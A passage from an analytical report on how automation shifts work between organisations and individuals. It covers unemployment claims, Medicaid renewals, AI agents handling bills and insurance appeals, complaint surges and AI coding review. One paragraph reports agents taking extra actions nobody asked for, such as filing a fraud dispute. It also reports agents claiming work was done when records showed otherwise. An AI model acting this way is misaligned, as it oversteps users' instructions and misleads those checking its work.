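Richardson and Pahlka estimated the queue's actual growth more cautiously, at 10,000 or more claims a day. They also wrote that the department could cope at 94 percent, although staff would have had to finish 50 percent more claims a day than on their best day. In either case, an improvement from 60 to 91 percent would have removed more than three quarters of the manual work and still left the queue growing.

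Identity checks caused 78 percent of the referrals to staff, some for trivial reasons. Software could flag a claim because the applicant had given a middle initial that was missing from the Social Security record. Richardson and Pahlka therefore recommended an automatic identity check by an outside company, ID.me, and estimated that it would raise the share of claims handled automatically to 91 percent. That estimate was probably optimistic. The software recorded only the first problem it found in each claim, so some claims that passed the new identity check would have failed a later one.

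Staff caught few impostors for all this effort. In a database of 183,167 identity cases from May to July, they identified 804 impostors, or 0.44 percent. When claimants appealed the department's identity decisions, judges overturned about half, so some of the 804 may have been genuine claimants.

These figures do not show that fraud was rare, because fraudsters who had someone's Social Security number could pass the automatic check. Richardson and Pahlka saw signs of large-scale organised fraud. The department believed that tens of thousands of people who never answered its letters were fraudsters. Some may have been, but the department could not tell them from claimants who had never received its letter. The investigators found unopened mail in its offices and 7,695 pending items with addresses too long for its database.

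It had meanwhile hired and reassigned staff quickly. Between January and August, the number of people checking identities rose from 20 to 460, and the number recalculating benefits rose from 42 to 557. But new employees needed about six months and an 800-page manual to learn to process claims, and experienced colleagues had to stop processing claims to teach them. Recalculations eventually took two to five times as long as they had in January. The investigators also found that the queue held no work for entry-level recalculation staff, because the waiting cases required years of experience.

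Hiring can make a queue longer because experienced employees have to train the new ones. An experienced employee could process 24 claims a day, so 100 of them could process 2,400. If each spent half the day training new colleagues, the department would immediately process 1,200 fewer claims a day and gain nothing from the new hires for six months.

The department also put hundreds of new employees on the phones. In the first week of August they answered 167,443 calls, but they could solve at most 1.4 percent of callers' problems on the first call, and almost all of those were forgotten passwords.

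Richardson and Pahlka advised the department to give new staff work that would help immediately, such as opening mail and checking identities, and to return experienced staff to claims. According to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *EDD announces reset* (2020), the department adopted this approach in September. It moved its most experienced staff from phones and training to the oldest and most complex claims, aiming to clear the backlog by January 2021. That month, the California State Auditor warned that the backlog could persist or grow, and found that the department's public figures misrepresented how many claims had delayed payments.

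### Medicaid renewals: 34 million people spared a form

The largest of these episodes began in April 2023. During the pandemic, states had removed almost nobody from Medicaid, although most continued to check whether people still qualified. Enrolment in Medicaid and a related programme for children had grown from 71 million to 94 million. States now had to check everyone again, and this time they could end people's coverage.

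Federal rules require states to start a Medicaid renewal with an automatic, or "ex parte", check. The state looks for evidence of eligibility in records it can already reach, such as the income a family reported for SNAP. If the evidence is sufficient, the state renews the person's coverage and sends a notice, which the person has to answer only if something in it is wrong. Otherwise the state sends a form and, in most cases, allows at least 30 days for a reply. If the person doesn't reply, they lose coverage for a "procedural" reason, meaning the state never established whether they still qualified.

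By mid-2024, states had renewed Medicaid coverage for more than 56 million people and ended it for more than 25 million, according to *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes* by Tolbert and Corallo (2024) of the health research organisation KFF. Of the renewals, 61 percent were automatic, or about 34 million people. Of the terminations, 69 percent were procedural, or about 17 million people.

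| Outcome | People | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Renewed automatically | 34 million | 42 percent |
| Renewed after sending in information | 22 million | 27 percent |
| Lost coverage for a procedural reason | 17 million | 21 percent |
| Found ineligible | 8 million | 10 percent |

If the paperwork takes half an hour per person, automatic renewal saved the public 17 million hours, about as many as 9,000 full-time employees work in a year. It also saved work for state employees, who had no forms to process for these people, though KFF does not say how many hours.

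But the 61 percent figure covers only people who kept their coverage. Automatic renewals made up 42 percent of all decisions. Of the roughly 47 million people states did not renew automatically, more than a third (17 million) lost coverage because their paperwork was incomplete. Some had moved to other insurance or knew they earned too much, so they had no reason to reply. GAO's *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance*, a report by Congress's auditors, notes that these procedural terminations can include both eligible and ineligible people. The 17 million is therefore a count of unresolved cases rather than an estimate of how many people wrongly lost coverage.

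The share of renewals completed automatically ranged from 90 percent or more in Arizona, North Carolina and Rhode Island to 11 percent or less in Pennsylvania and Texas. Differences between the people enrolled are unlikely to explain the whole gap. States had different computer systems, used different records and set different rules for accepting them, so the states with low rates could probably have completed many of their remaining renewals automatically.

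Results also improved within a year. Corallo and Tolbert (2024), in *How Did Medicaid Renewal Outcomes Change During the Unwinding?*, compared the first and twelfth months of each state's checks. The share of renewals completed automatically rose from 51 to 70 percent. Total terminations fell from 2.8 million to 1.6 million a month, and the share made for procedural reasons fell from 74 to 66 percent. The number of people who lost coverage for procedural reasons therefore fell by about half, from 2.1 million to 1.1 million a month.

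Better automation does not account for all of that fall. Seventeen states began with people they expected to be ineligible, and about 11 percent of cases from the twelfth month were still pending, compared with 4 percent from the first. But in Route Fifty's *Lessons learned from the Medicaid unwinding period* (2024), KFF's Jennifer Tolbert said that states renewed more people after they updated their systems' rules and used more sources of data. Automated checks left fewer cases unresolved because states found more of the evidence themselves.

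### One missing payslip, a whole family without insurance

Part of the improvement came from correcting a mistake in how states applied the automatic check. Medicaid's income limits are much higher for children than for adults. In most states an adult can earn up to about 133 percent of the federal poverty level, while the median state's limit for children is 255 percent. A state may therefore have enough evidence to renew a child's coverage but still need a payslip to renew the parent's.

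Many states' Medicaid systems checked each household as a unit. If a system lacked evidence of one parent's eligibility, it sent a form that covered the whole family. If no one returned the form, everyone lost coverage, including children whose eligibility the state could already confirm. In August 2023, the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) told states in *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023) that this broke federal rules.

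The arithmetic is the same as for the mortgage files. Suppose a system can confirm each member of a four-person family 80 percent of the time, and the failures are independent. It clears 80 percent of people if it decides person by person, but only 41 percent of families if it must confirm all four members before clearing any of them. The data are equally good either way, so the difference comes entirely from whether a case is one person or a whole family.

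CMS ordered states to restore coverage, fix their systems and stop the affected terminations in the meantime. States that could not fix the software immediately had several options, including checking every family that had not returned a form and renewing the eligible members by hand. This shifted work from families back to state employees at a time when 41 states reported that staff shortages were affecting applications and renewals.

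In September 2023, CMS announced that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage (*Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated*). GAO later reported that 29 states had made the error, which cost about 420,000 eligible people their coverage. In the seventh month of the checks, the share of renewals completed automatically rose from 57 to 68 percent. Corallo and Tolbert attribute the increase partly to CMS's enforcement and partly to other changes in states' procedures.

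### The national work requirement in 2027

States are about to repeat Arkansas's experiment on a much larger scale. Under H.R. 1, a federal law of July 2025, they must apply a work requirement from January 2027 to most adults who gained Medicaid through its expansion under the 2010 Affordable Care Act. These adults must show that they spend 80 hours a month on work or other qualifying activities, or that they are exempt. States must use the data available to them before asking people for proof, and must renew these adults' coverage every six months instead of every 12. The federal government can give states that are making a good-faith effort until the end of 2028 to comply.

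States are preparing for HR 1's Medicaid work reporting requirements by connecting their eligibility systems to more data sources. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Tracking Arkansas Implementation of HR 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* warns that many states may struggle with the extra work because their systems and staff are already strained by current workloads. The centre suggests watching call-centre wait times, application processing times and renewal outcomes for signs of whether a state is ready.

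Arkansas's earlier results allow a rough estimate of how much depends on the data. Its data matching excused about two thirds of people from reporting in 2018 and 87 percent in February 2019. The table applies these rates, and a hypothetical rate of 95 percent, to a million people. It shows how many would fail to report in a given month, first if 88 percent of those asked failed, as in Arkansas, and then if better help halved that rate.

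| Share cleared by data | People who must report | Fail to report, at Arkansas's rate | Fail to report, at half that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 333,000 | 293,000 | 147,000 |
| 87 percent | 130,000 | 114,000 | 57,000 |
| 95 percent | 50,000 | 44,000 | 22,000 |

How many people lose insurance will also depend on how often states check and how many chances people get to reply, so these figures are not forecasts. Better data and better help both matter. Raising the share of people cleared automatically from 87 to 95 percent would prevent about 70,000 failures per million people at Arkansas's failure rate. Halving the failure rate instead would prevent somewhat fewer. Help could include phone reporting, forms the state has already filled in, or AI assistants like those described in the next section.

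Whether data matching can confirm eligibility depends on why a person qualifies. In the survey by Sommers and colleagues, 39 percent of Arkansas respondents aged 30 to 49 worked more than 20 hours a week in 2018, 43 percent reported a disability, and 14 percent qualified in some other way, such as by studying or caring for a relative. Payroll records can confirm many of the jobs, though states' own wage records arrive quarterly and miss much informal work. There may be no official record of a person's disability or of the care they give a parent at home. Exemptions for parents should be easier to confirm. H.R. 1 exempts parents with a child under 14 at home, according to Arkansas Advocates for Children and Families' *What Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Could Mean for Arkansas Families*, and states often have children's ages on file.

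More frequent renewals will also increase the number of cases that automated checks cannot clear, unless the data improve. A state that now clears 70 percent of these adults automatically once a year has 30 exceptions a year for every 100 people. With two checks a year it will have 60, and it would have to clear 85 percent each time to get back to 30.

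## AI agents that deal with organisations for an individual

Customers and claimants also spend hours on forms, letters and phone queues, and an AI agent can now do part of that work. They too still have to complete the steps the agent can't finish and spend time checking the rest.

Suppose a tenant moves out of a flat at the end of March and then gets an electricity bill that runs to the end of May. The table splits the dispute into six steps, with invented times in minutes.

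| Step | What an agent can do in late 2026 | What the tenant still does | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the rule | Read the contract and the complaints procedure | Explain what happened | 30 | 5 |
| Write the complaint | Draft it, fill in the form and attach the lease | Check the facts | 45 | 10 |
| Prove identity | Usually nothing | Enter a code sent to the tenant's phone | 10 | 10 |
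| Wait and chase | Watch the deadline and send reminders | Nothing | 40 | 0 |
| Answer an unexpected question | Search the tenant's emails | Remember who had the keys in April | 15 | 15 |
| Agree to an outcome | Compare the offer with the bill | Decide whether to accept it | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | 150 | 50 |

The agent takes over nearly all of three steps that used to take 115 minutes, and the tenant saves 100 minutes, or two thirds of the total. The tenant still spends 50 minutes on the task, for four kinds of reason. The agent may lack the ability to do a step, or lack access to the website or phone line where it happens. It may lack the legal authority to act for the tenant. Or the tenant or the supplier may not trust it to act unchecked.

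### How often agents finish the job

The table assumes that the agent succeeds. ShellBench, a test published in November 2026, gives a rough idea of how often it would. Its 100 everyday tasks include reconciling expenses and answering long email threads. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes the test's workspaces as deliberately realistic, with short requests and a mixture of emails, receipts and spreadsheets. The best of the 12 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5 percent of the tasks (Faisal, 2026, *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*).

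If the agent failed four times in ten and the tenant then did the agent's three steps by hand, the dispute would take 96 minutes on average, and the saving would drop from two thirds to about a third. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because ShellBench's figure is for tasks completed in full, and a complaint the agent drafted with one mistake would still save the tenant some writing.

A dispute also depends on the company's rules. Sierra, which sells customer service agents, developed a family of tests called τ-bench to measure how well agents follow such rules. A language model plays the customer, the agent looks up and changes records, and the test compares the final database with the correct one. The agents in these tests work for the company, but a customer's agent would need many of the same skills.

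In the original test, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the best agents succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks. They completed fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks correctly in all eight of eight attempts. Leading models now pass more than 80 percent of tasks in the older retail, airline and telecom tests on a single attempt, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), a page on a harder banking test.

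The bank has 698 policy documents, and a typical task requires information from about 19 of them. In March 2026 the best model passed 25.5 percent of tasks on a single attempt and 9.3 percent on four attempts in a row. GPT-5.5 later passed 37.4 and 20.6 percent. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, has since found that Qwen3.8 Max passes 51.3 percent on a single attempt. Finding the right documents was only part of the difficulty. In March, when Sierra gave agents the relevant documents at the start, the best one still passed only about 40 percent of tasks.

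GPT-5.5 passed about 20 percent of tasks four times in a row. If it had the same 37.4 percent chance of passing each task, it would have done so on only 2 percent, so it must do some tasks reliably and fail others nearly every time. A company that handles thousands of similar requests can find out which tasks are safe to hand over, but a tenant who disputes one bill every few years can't, and has to check the agent's work each time.

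Phone calls are harder still. In *τ-Voice*, a version of the test with spoken conversations, a text-based model completed 85 percent of tasks, while voice agents completed 31 to 51 percent even with clear sound.

### Logging in, and having permission

A better model wouldn't help much with the identity check. The supplier sends a code to the tenant's phone to confirm that the tenant is there, so the check is useful only if software can't pass it alone. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, point out that an agent able to write a whole application may still get stuck on a complicated login, and that no digital agent can attend an appointment in person. But CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out software, no longer reliably distinguish people from machines. Organisations may respond with stricter identity checks,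 which would add to the person's share of the work.

The agent also needs legal authority, and having the tenant's password may still not give it the right to settle the dispute. Claims management companies file large numbers of compensation claims for delayed flights and keep part of the money, but customers hire them for that defined purpose. An instruction like "sort out my electricity bill" leaves open whether the agent may accept half the disputed amount. If it accepts, the supplier can't be sure that the tenant agreed. Asking the tenant to approve the offer takes a few minutes and avoids a second dispute.

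Agents also sometimes do more than they were asked. Sierra found that many models carried out a request correctly and then took an extra action, such as filing a fraud dispute after ordering a replacement card. In ShellBench, 15.7 percent of attempts failed at least one safety check. The tenant also cannot rely on the agent's own report of what it did. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes a Microsoft test that grades agents on the records they leave behind and ignores what they write about their work. The tenant can similarly check the account to see whether the bill has changed.

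Duplex, Google's service for booking restaurant tables by phone, had problems of both ability and trust. In 2019 Google told the *New York Times* that call-centre workers started about 25 percent of the calls, and Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019) adds that another 15 percent needed a person to step in. If the 15 percent refers to calls that the software started, the software completed about 64 percent of all calls alone. In the newspaper's own tests, people made three of the four successful bookings. In one call, Duplex had apparently missed signs that tables were available. Google also passed requests to people when the name looked like a prank, the phone number was foreign or the restaurant was in a hotel, according to Android Authority (2019). In both situations Google's workers did the remaining work, so diners had almost nothing to do.

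More recent evidence suggests that people mainly use AI for the writing. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases from 11 countries and other jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources linked a surge in requests to AI. In 87 percent of the cases, AI had made it easy to produce sophisticated text, and people nearly always handled the rest of the process themselves. The researchers found no clear sign of agents working through government websites on their own. They may have missed some, because officials can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter, but a form with only a name, a date and ticked boxes has no prose to recognise.

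### Appealing against a health insurer

Health insurers in the United States often require prior authorisation, meaning that they must approve a treatment before the patient has it. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) reports that insurers use AI to deny care and that patients can use it to appeal those denials.

Patients are suing UnitedHealth Group over nH Predict, an algorithm used in decisions about care after a hospital stay. In March 2026, a judge ordered the company to hand over documents. Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*, reports the plaintiffs' allegation that more than 90 percent of claim denials were reversed on appeal. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so even if the allegation is true, it doesn't mean that 90 percent of all denials were wrong.

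Official data show a lower but still substantial success rate for appeals. *Half of Denials Get Reversed* (Potter, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's analysis of figures that insurers had to disclose for 2025. Five large insurers denied more than 10 percent of standard requests in most of their plans, and patients who appealed won about half the time. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) reports that success varies with the type of insurance, from about 35 percent in plans sold under the Affordable Care Act to over 80 percent in Medicare Advantage, the private version of public insurance for older people. It also cites a survey of more than 4,500 working-age adults with private insurance, in which 21 percent said that they or a relative had received a denial in the past year. Only about half of those had appealed.

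AI can make it much easier to appeal a health insurance denial. GetMyYes' *Health insurance appeal help, step by step* advertises a service that explains a photographed denial letter in plain English for free and prepares an appeal for $5. AI can also find useful precedents. In Unell's example, an insurer requires an X-ray before it will pay for an MRI scan. If a state regulator has already overturned a similar decision, the AI can reuse the regulator's reasoning.

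The patient still has to check the medical facts, send the appeal before the deadline (GetMyYes sends nothing automatically) and, if the insurer refuses again, decide whether to ask for an independent review. The treating doctor may also need to write a letter explaining why the treatment is necessary. AI can draft the letter, but the doctor has to read it and take responsibility for it. If every patient in the survey had appealed, doctors would have faced about twice as many requests for such letters. Doctors' time could then become the bottleneck, however quickly patients prepared their part.

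The success rates above cover appeals of every kind, so they are no evidence that an appeal written with AI does better. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found no such advantage in complaints that people without a lawyer had filed in US federal courts. He identified probable AI use from features of the writing. Judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the complaints that seemed to be AI-written and 53.6 percent of the others, and the first group did not win more often. People who turn to AI may have had weaker cases to begin with, but the result is still a reason not to judge these tools by how professional their letters look.

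### More complaints than before

When complaining takes less effort, people complain about things they would once have let go. This effect predates chatbots. Schmitz and colleagues cite a study of Boston, where reports rose by a third after the city introduced an app for requesting city services.

The best figures on AI come from the US federal courts. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases not brought by prisoners. Cases in which at least one side had no lawyer made up about 11 percent of the total for years, then rose to 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. Their number rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. By mid-2025, the average case of this kind produced 23.3 docket entries, such as motions and orders, in its first six months, compared with 16.9 before AI. With more cases and more entries in each, total entries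 per court rose 158 percent. Judges and clerks have to deal with many of these entries, though the count doesn't measure the hours they spend.

Whether AI caused the increase is disputed. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that filings had been rising since 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debt grew. In 2025 federal agencies also cut back on bringing cases for people who can't afford a lawyer. The response adds that AI-text detectors often make mistakes. Shah and Levy partly answer this last objection. Their detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before AI, so false alarms can't explain why it flagged 18 percent of complaints in early 2026, though it may have missed AI-written text that people had edited.

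Going by Cohen-Sasson's figures, AI-written complaints seem to account for only part of the rise. Filings by plaintiffs without a lawyer grew from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, so the increase made up about 35 percent of the later filings. After subtracting the share his method would have flagged before AI, he found signs of AI in 13.9 percent of freely written complaints in the two categories he studied. The rest of the increase could come from AI use that leaves no trace, such as asking a chatbot whether a grievance is worth a lawsuit, or from the causes listed in the Georgetown response.

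Complaints bodies report similar increases, and the cause is again uncertain. The Property Ombudsman, which settles housing disputes in the UK, received over 50 percent more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) lists AI as one reason, alongside housing reforms and greater awareness of consumer rights. *Generative complaints* also shows a broad rise over three years in monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies, but calls the evidence for AI's role "circumstantial and anecdotal".

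Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, attribute most of a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025 to AI. Schmitz and colleagues report some submissions of more than 4,000 pages and no evidence that claimants have become more likely to win.

### Whether both sides together save work

A hypothetical complaints office shows how total human effort could go up or down. Before AI, the office receives 1,000 complaints a month. Each takes a member of the public three hours to write and the staff four hours to settle. AI then cuts the writing time to half an hour, and the office receives 50 percent more complaints.

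| Situation | Complaints | Hours spent by the public | Hours spent by staff | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| AI helps the public write | 1,500 | 750 | 6,000 | 6,750 |
| The complaints are also longer, and staff need five hours for each | 1,500 | 750 | 7,500 | 8,250 |
| AI helps staff too, and they need two hours for each | 1,500 | 750 | 3,000 | 3,750 |

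In the second row, the total hardly changes, but the staff work 2,000 more hours. The burden shifts in the opposite direction from Indiana, where claimants took on work that caseworkers used to do. Longer complaints turn the small saving in total hours into a loss. To get back to 4,000 staff hours, the office would have to cut its time per complaint by a third.

If complaints to an office rise enough, even very successful automation may not reduce its staff's work. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports a fivefold increase in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator by September 2026 and attributes it to people using AI. An earlier study found AI-written text in only 18 percent of the regulator's complaints, according to *Generative complaints*, so there are probably other causes too. Whatever the cause, if complaints rise fivefold and software finishes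 80 percent of them, the staff must handle as many as they did before automation.

Organisations can also make complaining harder again. Among the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments introduced AI tools in 21 and added obstacles in 14. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Obstacles work quickly, but they deter poorer and less confident people most. A milder approach is to ask for less text. Ireland's Data Protection Commission advises people to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*). A form that asks only for the facts staff need would save time on both sides and leave little for a chatbot to add.

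Some of the additional work is worth doing, such as an appeal that gets a treatment the insurer should have covered for a patient who would otherwise have given up. Hours per correctly settled case are therefore a better measure than total hours. An insurer that loses half of its appeals could lower that figure by identifying the kinds of request it keeps approving on appeal and approving them the first time.

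## Software teams: AI writes the code, people review it

Software teams have much the same problem as the complaints offices. AI has made it easy to write something that another person then has to read. On a software team, though, the writers are usually also the readers, so a developer who saves an hour of programming may spend part of it reading code that a colleague's AI wrote.

### How a change reaches users

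Suppose customers want a button that exports their invoices as a spreadsheet. A developer prepares the change separately from the shared code and submits it as a "pull request", a proposal that colleagues can read, comment on and approve. Once someone merges it, the change becomes part of the product. The table shows the usual six steps for adding the button.

| Step | What an AI coding agent can do in late 2026 | What people still do |
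|---|---|---|
| Specify | Draft a description and ask questions | Decide whether unpaid invoices belong in the spreadsheet |
| Write | Produce nearly all the code | Correct the agent when it misreads the request |
| Test | Write tests, run them and repair failures | Make sure the tests cover what customers need |
| Review | Read the change and comment on it | Read some changes closely and approve others at a glance |
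| Merge | Approve routine changes, where the team allows it | Approve the rest |
| Maintain | Write many of the later fixes | Understand the code well enough to answer for it |

*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, gives three reasons why people still have to step in. Models have trouble working out what the user wants, respecting unwritten constraints, and foreseeing the long-term consequences of a change.

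Even before agents, developers in large organisations spent 10 to 15 percent of their hours reviewing other people's code, according to *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026). If every developer produced ten times as many changes and colleagues read each one as carefully as before, review alone would take 100 to 150 percent of everyone's time. This is another case of Amdahl's law, because writing each change gets faster while reviewing it takes as long as before.

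### Three attempts to measure the time saved

Early experiments with AI coding tools found that developers finished set exercises 21 to 56 percent faster. One exercise was to write a very basic web server, which is much easier than changing a large program that other people depend on.

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested AI on developers' real work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. They recorded how long they worked, including time spent on corrections after a colleague's review.

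Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20 percent. A task that takes two hours without AI would have taken them about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but they would have believed it took 1 hour 36 minutes.

The 19 percent figure is now dated. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and only 44 percent of them had used Cursor, the main editing tool, before. AI also had less to add because the developers knew their projects well, and the projects had strict standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The gap between what developers believed and what was measured is still relevant, because it gives reason to distrust any figure based on developers' own impressions.

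METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. It kept the same design but paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150. It published the results the following February (METR 2026).

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19 percent | +2 to +39 percent |
| Second experiment, returning developers | 10 | −18 percent | −38 to +9 percent |
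| Second experiment, new developers | 47 | −4 percent | −15 to +9 percent |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so on their own they don't establish that AI saved time. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

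A single task of that kind can change the result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47 percent. If the developer leaves out the long task, the experiment shows no saving.

Some developers also ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and then had trouble saying how long each task had taken. METR thinks only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which limits the error, but the missing developers probably include those who gain most from AI.

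METR then surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

The two answers can differ because people take on work they would never have done by hand. Suppose a researcher's usual tasks fill a 40-hour week. With AI they take 25 hours, and the researcher spends the other 15 building charts that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The week's work would now take 120 hours by hand, three times as much as before. If the charts together are worth half as much as the usual tasks, the researcher has produced only 1.5 times the value. The usual tasks matter most for measuring how much labour AI saves, and the time they take fell by 38 percent.

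These answers are opinions, and only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the published work of only two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

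### A company told to double its output

Company records avoid some of these problems because nobody has to remember or guess. In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

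The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as created by AI.

To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues used the difference-in-differences method from the Indiana welfare study, comparing developers who started using AI with colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and was higher with heavier use, reaching about 1.5 times the old level at April 2026 usage. The rest of the increase came for everyone at once in early 2026. It may have come from better models or from something else at the company, so AI alone raised output to somewhere between 1.5 and 2.09 times the old level.

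Although AI wrote nine tenths of the pull requests, the human time per pull request fell by a third to a half. Developers were active on about 15 days a month instead of 14, but He and colleagues attribute at most a fifth of the gain to the extra days.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply cutting their work into smaller pieces. The additional pull requests were more often new features or bug fixes than routine upkeep. However, more lines may only mean wordier code, and nobody measured what the additional features were worth to customers.

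The gain depended heavily on the age of the code. Starting to use AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the estimate was 12 percent and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. That fits METR's first experiment, where experienced developers worked on large, mature projects. Conditions at the company were also unusually favorable to AI, with no limit on spending for the tools. Spending on Claude Code, its main tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

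Reviewing changed even more than writing did. The table sets the number of pull requests and reviewers in early 2025 at 100.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| People who review | 100 | 150 |
| Share of pull requests with any human review | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| Share with a written comment from a person | 39 percent | 21 percent |
| Share with an AI review | 19 percent | 84 percent |

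Because the total number of pull requests tripled, these percentages understate the change. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The number that people commented on rose by about two-thirds, but there were also more reviewers, and the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month. Approvals without comment roughly doubled per reviewer.

The doubled output therefore came partly from reviewing less, which left developers more time to produce changes. To keep the old standard, each person would have had to review twice as many pull requests. If reviews had taken 10 to 15 percent of working time before, as in Monperrus's figure, they would have taken 20 to 30 percent, or 35 to 52 percent if the longer changes also took proportionally longer to read.

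Changes that people reviewed moved slowly. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-created took about 20 percent longer to finish after the first human review. They drew about 9 percent more human comments but no more rounds of revision, so the delay doesn't seem to come from worse code. Before the rush, nine out of ten pull requests with written human comments were finished within about 63 hours. At the worst point this took 114 hours, and in 2026 it still took around 73. The company's overall delays still shortened, because more changes skipped human review.

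Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (a "revert") fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-created change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reverts count only the mistakes that someone noticed and chose to undo, and they are a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain. The amount of code the company has to maintain grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million in roughly the two years to 2026.

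### Fast merges, long discussions and no review at all

Open-source projects publish their code and often accept changes from strangers, so researchers can study far more pull requests than one company has. The researchers' findings seem to conflict.

- *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects. It found no recorded review for 61 percent of them, and no visible human participation for 84 percent.
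- He and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that pull requests from agents merge faster than human ones but that projects accept fewer of them.
- Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

All of these can be true at once, because they describe different groups of pull requests. The invented figures below show how.

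| Outcome | 100 human pull requests | 100 agent pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within an hour, no recorded review | 28 | 50 |
| Closed, no recorded review | 2 | 10 |
| Merged after review | 57, after 30 hours | 20, after 40 hours |
| Closed after review | 13 | 20 |
| Total merged | 85 | 70 |
| Median time to merge | 30 hours | 1 hour |
| Rounds of review, when there is a review | 2.0 | 2.2 |

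Here the agents' changes merge much faster at the median, yet projects accept fewer of them. Most get no review, and those that do take longer and need more rounds. Researchers will therefore report faster merging if they look only at merged changes, but extra work if they look only at review conversations.

Some of the quick merges may have been reviewed carefully. A maintainer (someone responsible for a project) may have asked an agent for a small fix, read it and merged it without commenting. Quick rejections can also have causes other than bad code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises research in which common reasons for failure included duplicate changes, failed automatic checks and reviewers who never came back to the discussion.

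Results also depend on which agents a study covers. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 9,428 agent-written pull requests in 489 Python projects, up to November 2025. The projects merged 77 percent of them, including 90 percent of those from OpenAI's Codex and 38 percent of those from Devin. Codex accounted for nearly two thirds of the pull requests, and without it the overall rate drops to 55 percent. People may have given the agents different kinds of work, so these rates are not a ranking of the agents.

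In the same study, merged changes from agents were about as likely as human ones to introduce bugs, or slightly less likely. But the agents mostly did repetitive, well-defined tasks, and the comparison left out the changes that maintainers had rejected.

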